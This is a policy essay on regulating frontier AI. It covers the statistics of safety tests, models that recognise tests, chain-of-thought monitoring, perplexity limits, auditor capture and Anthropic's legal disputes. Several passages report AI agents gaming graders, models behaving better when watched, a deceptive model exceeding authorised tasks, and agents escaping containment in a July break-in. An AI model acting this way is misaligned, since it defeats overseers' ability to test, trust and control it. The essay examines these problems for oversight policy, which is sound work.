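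Capability tests can also run out of hard tasks. METR rates models by how long the hardest software tasks they can complete would take a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. The range was so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest problems in the set. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's figure was at least 16 hours, near the top of what METR could measure without new tasks.

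### What a pass is worth

Suppose 2% of new models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, 200 are dangerous, and the test misses 40 of them. Of the 9,800 safe models, 9,310 pass. A model that passes is therefore dangerous with probability 40 / 9,350, or 0.43%. In general, if d is the share of models that are dangerous, s the share of those that the test catches and f the share of safe models that it wrongly fails:

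chance that a passing model is dangerous = d(1 − s) / [d(1 − s) + (1 − d)(1 − f)]

| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a passing model is dangerous | 0.43% | 1.7% |
| Chance that a failing model is dangerous | 25% | 7.5% |
| Chance of at least one dangerous model in 50 independent passes | 19% | 57% |

Failing the better test raises the probability that a model is dangerous about 12-fold, while passing it lowers that probability by a factor of less than five. Passing the worse test barely changes the probability. With either test, most models that fail are safe, so a strict regulator would delay many safe models.

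The last row holds only if the test's mistakes are unrelated. But models from one company share training methods, so a test that misses a flaw in one will probably miss it in the next. This correlation lowers the chance that at least one dangerous model passes, but raises the chance that several do.

Nobody knows the values of d and s. To measure how many dangerous models a test catches, researchers would need models they already knew were dangerous. They can deliberately train a flaw into a model and see whether auditors find it, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than an unintended one.

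### When a model recognises a test

Many tests look artificial because they feature an invented company, overly tidy files and an unguarded password. Recent models often recognize them as tests. OpenAI's Astra did so about half the time, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects recognition to increase. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he also predicts that today's main methods of checking alignment will become less reliable.

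Recognising a test matters if a model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching. There is some evidence of this. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, used to represent being in a test, it misbehaved somewhat more often. But recognising a test does not always improve behaviour, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that a scorer would grade them and attacked to get a better grade.

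If a dangerous model recognises a share q of the test scenarios and behaves well in those, the test catches fewer such models:

new catch rate = old catch rate × (1 − q)

On this simple assumption, if the model recognises three-quarters of the scenarios, the 80% test becomes the 20% test. Repeating the same scenarios won't help if the model recognises them every time. More realistic scenarios would help, and testers can make them by copying situations from real use.

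Good results are also hard to interpret when a model can recognize that it is being tested. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published automated misalignment scores for four recent Claude models. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives them as 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. The larger models seem better behaved, but Kaplan cautions that they are also more aware of being tested.

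Testers can check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs that it recognizes the test, but this method is becoming less dependable. Kaplan accepts that stronger models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought when told to.

Capability tests are less exposed to the problem, since a model would have to do badly on purpose to hide a skill. A good result in a hacking exercise is good evidence of skill even if the model knew it was an exercise.

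### Decisions that turned on test results

Tests have stopped at least one important release. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI acted on the test results even though it had presumably spent a great deal on the model.

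When a model passes a test that an earlier version failed, outsiders need to know what changed, because training can remove a bad habit or teach the model to avoid showing it in the test. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a dangerous model passes by luck. If a developer tested five dangerous versions with a test that catches 80% of dangerous models, and the results were independent, there would be a 67% chance that at least one passed (1 − 0.8^5). A regulator should therefore see every failed attempt as well as the final pass.

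OpenAI had been less cautious with the original Astra, which it released despite its testers' doubts. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, observes that the major developers already test before release, and that the harder task is to give the tests "teeth". In both Astra cases, OpenAI itself decided how to respond to the results.

Anthropic relied on less direct evidence to judge Claude Mythos 5.2's abilities in biology. In November 2026 the company concluded that the model had not crossed its higher threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. It already treated the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, for weapons that are not novel. Examiners can let a model attack a simulated network, but they cannot responsibly let one create a new pathogen, so they have to rely on substitutes such as related scientific problems and the opinions of specialists. Even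 the laboratory trial with 153 novices tested only ordinary techniques. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but doubted that tests like these would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

### Westover and Sheffield's objection

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, think these problems make case-by-case regulation unworkable. They published their essay on 30 November 2026, the same day as Amodei's five principles. According to Common Dreams, they argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future, so judging models one at a time is bound to fail. They add that it could do harm, because companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

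The invented figures show how approving models could do harm if people don't realize that a test is weak. A model that passes the 20% test has a 1.7% chance of being dangerous, down from 2%. If hospitals and power companies relied on approved models 20% more than they would have relied on untested ones, the public would be slightly worse off than with no test. With the 80% test, they would have to rely on approved models nearly five times as much before the benefit disappeared.

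Westover and Sheffield's claim is too broad when applied to hacking, where AISI's exercises have repeatedly found dangerous abilities, sometimes within weeks of a model's announcement. The claim is much more persuasive when applied to alignment, and to models far more capable than today's. A regulator could avoid giving false assurance by refusing to approve any model whose results were unclear, though for the strongest models that might amount to a pause.

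### Inspecting the training

Supporters of case-by-case regulation can reply that examiners need not rely on the finished model, because training records can reveal where a habit came from. One example is the probing that OpenAI's training had reinforced before the July attack. An inspector with access to those records could have raised it in time, even if the finished model had behaved well in an ordinary test.

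*It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) calls for legal rules on research and testing themselves. The incidents of summer 2026, which also affected government websites in Australia and the United States, came from badly designed experiments, not products on sale. This complicates any law that demands more testing, because finding out whether a model can hack requires letting it try, and the July attack began in such a test. A law that makes dangerous-capability tests compulsory should therefore also set standards for containing them.

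Brundage and colleagues would have auditors interview staff and examine the whole company, including its training processes and how it allocates computing power. They say current practice reaches at most the lowest of their four levels of assurance. The top two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so for now inspecting a model's training works best when the company is honest.

### Leaving a margin

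Engineers allow for uncertainty about a bridge by building it to carry several times the expected load. A regulator could similarly act well before a model's abilities reached a level considered dangerous. The safety margin would depend on how precisely tests can measure those abilities and how fast the abilities grow between tests.

METR's figures suggest that the margin would have to be large. Its upper estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, 5.5 times its central estimate of 12 hours. A regulator would have to use the upper estimate to be confident that no model exceeded a limit. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every five months, this would set developers back about a year. Better tests would shrink the margin, so developers would have a reason to pay for them.

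Margins make less sense for alignment, because there is no agreed scale for measuring it. Examiners can say that one model completes tasks twice as long as another can, but it is unclear what "half as deceptive" would mean, or how little deception would be safe in a system that ran millions of times a day.

### Watching after release

Monitoring gives a developer another chance to catch dangerous models that the tests missed. Suppose it stops 90% of these models before they do serious harm. The chance that at least one of 50 approved models causes such harm then falls from 19% to about 2% with the better test, and from 57% to about 8% with the worse one. Monitoring helps this much if it fails for different reasons than the tests do. But a model that can hide its intentions from examiners may also hide them from monitors, in which case monitoring adds much less.

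Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust a model or the software around it. They want each finding to expire automatically when its assumptions no longer hold, and new reviews after major changes or serious incidents. Kaplan thinks separate monitoring models can still detect specific misconduct, such as escaping a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if developers make the monitors more capable as the models grow. Neither these audit rules nor monitoring models work once a model's weights have been published.

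### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a way to set limits without knowing in advance which dangerous ability to test for. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that an AI vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if it is perfectly aligned. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve.

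Their preferred yardstick is perplexity, alongside other evaluations. It measures how well a model predicts the next token in text that it has not seen in training. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens

Pachocki published figures for how well OpenAI's models predict the company's own internal code, where a lower number means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or roughly 50%, but does not know what they will be.

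That uncertainty is the main argument for his measure. Examiners can test only for dangers they have thought of, but perplexity has kept falling as models gained abilities nobody had predicted. Under his plan, developers would stop at an agreed level until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a certain milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of chains of thought. The plan leaves out what the milestone is, how to measure it and who would verify it, as Reuters noted in a report relayed by IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*.

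### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but not the idea of relying on it for a limit. Perplexity, which he calls pretraining loss, describes a model before reinforcement learning, and much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and IT之家 report these figures:

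| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The same problem appears over a longer period. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have permitted almost all of OpenAI's progress between the two.

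Kaplan also expects developers to respond to a limit in ways that make it less useful. They could manipulate the measurement, for instance by choosing text that their model predicts badly. They could put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores, much as the July agents did. The limit might therefore push companies towards a riskier way of improving AI. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds from Kaplan's reply that developers could spend the wait finding better training methods.

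Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity does not measure progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI would each gain from a limit that stopped the other. They measure perplexity on different data and in different units, so outsiders cannot tell which company a given limit would stop first.

Perplexity may still be a better measure than training compute, which most current laws use. According to Faisal, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act set their threshold at 10^26, so a rule that counts each model's operations separately could miss much of the current frontier. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who prefers perplexity because much of the recent acceleration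 seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measures: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the figures, and developers would wait before using a new model to build the next. These measures would catch a model like o3, but they have the same weaknesses as ordinary tests. Benchmarks run out of hard tasks, and a model that can evade monitors may hold back when it recognises a test. Pachocki's plan has a similar weakness later, because developers could lift the first limit only after someone judged that people could monitor the models well enough.

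## Whether regulators would resist capture and misuse of their power

Accurate tests are of little use if the officials who act on the results serve the wrong interests. Companies might capture the regulator, shaping the rules or their enforcement to suit themselves. A government might also misuse its control of AI to punish opponents or gather power. A remedy for one problem can make the other worse. For example, requiring a judge's permission to block a model would make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike, but also harder to stop a dangerous model from a company they like.

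### How companies gain influence over their regulator

Capture can happen without corruption. Rules with high fixed costs burden small developers far more than large ones, so a large company can gain from a strict rule. Most American proposals limit this effect by exempting smaller developers from the heaviest duties.

Regulators also depend on the industry's expertise and often have to ask the companies what is dangerous and what is feasible. The companies may answer honestly and still leave out measures they would rather not take.

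Staff also move between evaluators and the companies they evaluate. Karpf keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator who has a desk at Anthropic and the same skills as its employees, but earns a fifth as much, will eventually apply for one of those jobs. An evaluator who hopes to be hired has a reason to avoid writing a damaging report.

Auditors who depend on their clients are under similar pressure. Suppose a developer pays an auditor a fee F each year and would drop it with probability s after a harsh report. If the auditor is lenient instead, the regulator finds out with probability d and takes away its licence, which is worth V. An auditor that cares only about money will be lenient if:

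s × F > d × V

Suppose an auditor earns a $20 million fee from a developer and has a 50% chance of losing that client if it reports strictly. If it is lenient, it has a 2% chance of being caught and losing a licence worth $200 million. Leniency then saves the auditor an expected $10 million and costs it an expected $4 million. The regulator could remove this incentive by catching more than 5% of lenient reports. Alternatively, someone other than the developer could choose the auditor, which would bring the chance of losing the client over a strict report close to zero.

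### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. Boeing chose and paid the people who represented the agency on the 737 MAX. About 45 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of roughly 1,500 people.

The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In September 2020 the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. At least four of the employees representing the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives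 who replied had perceived potential undue pressure. An international panel of regulators found in 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made it hard for officials to see what the software could do.

Delegation explains only part of what went wrong, because FAA officials also had the evidence and the power to act after the first crash. The agency's own analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash followed about three months later.

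Congress tightened the system in December 2020 but kept delegation. The FAA must now approve each employee who represents it, and must review certain critical design features itself before delegating work on them.

California's and New York's disclosure laws rely on the developer even more than the FAA relied on Boeing, because no official certifies the result. OpenAI's internal safety reviews have the same weakness. Illinois's audits and the FRONTIER Act would bring in outsiders, but developers would still choose and pay them. The FRONTIER Act would also require a verifier to send its report to the government and the company at the same time, which would make it harder to hide a bad test result. Government testing, which AISI does and the EU's AI Office can demand, avoids Boeing's conflict of interest, provided the agency has enough staff to do it.

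### Evaluators and the companies they evaluate

Karpf objects to letting companies set the pace of AI at all. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei would revise them if they got in the company's way. Karpf expects embedded evaluators without the legal backing that bank supervisors have to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who writes that METR, the nonprofit Anthropic has let in, lacks independence and staff, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has.

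The Enron comparison suggests that legally requiring outside audits would not be enough either. Securities law already required Enron to have one, but Andersen earned $25 million from that audit in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for Enron, so it had a great deal to lose by offending its client. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting such side work and creating a board to inspect auditors, funded mainly by a levy on public companies.

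METR has personal ties to the industry. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the July break-in, used to work at Open Philanthropy, whose main funder was an early investor in Anthropic. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. It has also published findings critical of its hosts, including criticism of Anthropic's August risk report. But METR's investigators at OpenAI admitted that not wanting to discourage future invitations had affected some of their judgement calls.

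Karpf wrote in September, before Amodei called for a law forcing every frontier developer to admit evaluators. Such a law would resolve the objection about authority but would not close the gap in pay.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would make large developers test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, report on new models, protect whistleblowers and tell the Commerce Department about major incidents. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and would have 72 hours to notify the department of any imminent danger.

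Under the leaked Anthropic draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noted in comments collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that the department would also have to show why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer.

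The draft would also override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are most of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted. Calvin thought another clause was meant to stop states themselves from suspending dangerous models. He said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and that passing it would leave people less protected than they are now.

Many critics compared Anthropic's leaked draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports their complaint that evaluators could certify themselves instead of needing a licence. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected auditors to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. In the formula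 above, the draft left s high and removed the licence that an auditor would fear losing.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft bill in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft put Anthropic's June framework into legislative language and left out some of what the company wanted. He promised to rewrite the preemption clause so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He thought courts should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model, but accepted that the requirements for using that power must not be so strict that nobody ever used it.

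Cimino also pointed out that the draft covered internal use and required developers to report a model that escaped containment and got into outside systems. By his description, OpenAI would have had to report the July break-in. But a judge could have stopped its agents only after finding an imminent risk of much greater damage than they caused.

The draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier position. Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes the company's statement in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". On 30 November Amodei promised to make his five principles for a stronger law one of his top priorities as chief executive. The law would leave states largely free to go further. Bullock liked Amodei's essay but criticised Anthropic's record. Common Dreams quotes him as saying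 that Anthropic had used its influence to support only one federal bill, which attempted none of what Amodei describes. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong laws, and proposed that someone write the bill described in the essay and see whether Anthropic backs it.

Bullock's prediction may be too broad when applied to the states. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that it disagreed with other technology companies over a bill requiring outside evaluations every four months. But SB 53 added little to what Anthropic already did. The October draft is better evidence of what the company wants from a law that could stop its own models, though it doesn't show whether Anthropic was protecting its revenue or itself from a hostile administration. Bullock acknowledged the second possibility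 in October, writing that even people who take safety seriously might want weaker emergency powers if they distrusted the executive branch.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic had reason to distrust the government. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

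On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude as essential to national security. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department then issued formal designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

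On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government's entire rationale was a four-page memo, which an official wrote on the first working day after Hegseth's announcement. In it, the official warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation and complained about the company's hostility in the press. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the department has deployed it. Two days after writing the memo, the official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott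 the company.

A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, 2–1. The statute in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The second statute also covers a supplier that might "otherwise manipulate" one, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority, unlike Lin, saw no causal connection between the designation and Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation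 of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports her view that a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, though other federal agencies can still use Claude. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

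The department had a legitimate interest in the dispute. An army shouldn't have to rely on software that may refuse an order, and Lin's ruling leaves the department free to buy from someone else. She found abuse in the penalties that went beyond choosing another supplier. None of those penalties came from an AI safety law, so rejecting tight regulation would not remove the danger of such abuse. But a new power to block models would give a vindictive official another way to punish a company.

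### Leicht's warning about security controls

Control of AI could also help a government gain power over ordinary people. In a conversation with Mounk, a political scientist, Dean Ball said that American agencies can already buy sensitive data about citizens from commercial vendors, but have had too few analysts to study it closely. AI agents could do that work for almost nothing, without any change in the law. Mounk worried that there was no good answer, because leaving the technology in private hands is dangerous too.

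In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht argues that security controls will concentrate power in the executive. He expects officials to ask whether a model could be stolen, whether competitors could distil it and whether users could bypass its safeguards. Companies can honestly answer only that these things are unlikely or would take time, so officials will add restrictions. Companies will mostly comply, partly because they fear something worse. Leicht thinks the resulting control could last, since a government could use the best AI to monitor chips and watch for rival developers. Intelligence agencies or political appointees might then control frontier AI.

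Part of this has already happened, with the June export restrictions on Anthropic's models and the National Security Agency's role in the voluntary reviews. But the government lifted those restrictions after 18 days, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, and Leicht concedes that governments failed to control encryption. He accepts that the security risks are real, so he would divide power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside bodies. His argument is stronger against informal control than against a statute that specifies who decides and on what grounds.

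### Testing the safeguards

The two rulings on Anthropic show how much the grounds for intervention matter, since the looser statute survived. A law that let officials block a model only over specified catastrophic dangers would be hard to use in a contract dispute. But Anthropic's draft also required the danger to be imminent, which protects companies but leaves the public less safe. A judge who asked whether disaster was close or likely would allow the model in the earlier example, despite its expected harm of $50 billion. Congress could limit which kinds of harm count without requiring them to be probable.

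Judicial review helped Anthropic quickly in California, where Lin suspended the government's actions within a month, but much less in Washington. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court there refused in April to suspend the other designation, citing an active military conflict, and did not decide the case until September. Judges tend to defer when officials invoke national security, as officials probably would in most disputes over a frontier model. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes are irreversible. An immediate order that lapsed within days unless a judge had examined the evidence would meet his concern and give companies more protection than the FRONTIER Act's 45 days.

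Publishing a regulator's reasons helps guard against both capture and misuse of power. Once the government had to defend its memo in court, it dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. The FAA's estimate of 15 further crashes became public only in December 2019, after the second crash. If the agency had published it a year earlier, airlines and pilots could have demanded that the aircraft stay on the ground. A regulator would have to withhold details that could help someone build a weapon, but it could still publish its standards and its conclusion.

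Experimental evidence supports independent funding and random assignment. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported in 2013 on a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of random assignment. A smokestack reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about a model's alignment. With only a few qualified AI evaluators and a few developers, random assignment would often pair the same ones again, and an evaluator could still hope for a job with a developer they had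 assessed.

None of this forces a captured regulator to act. A company will sue over an order that blocks its model but won't challenge an approval it should not have received. Some American environmental laws let citizens sue an agency that neglects a duty, and an AI law could let people outside the industry do the same. Such suits succeed only where the law requires the agency to act, so Congress would have to name findings that the Commerce Department must act on, such as a verifier's report of imminent danger.
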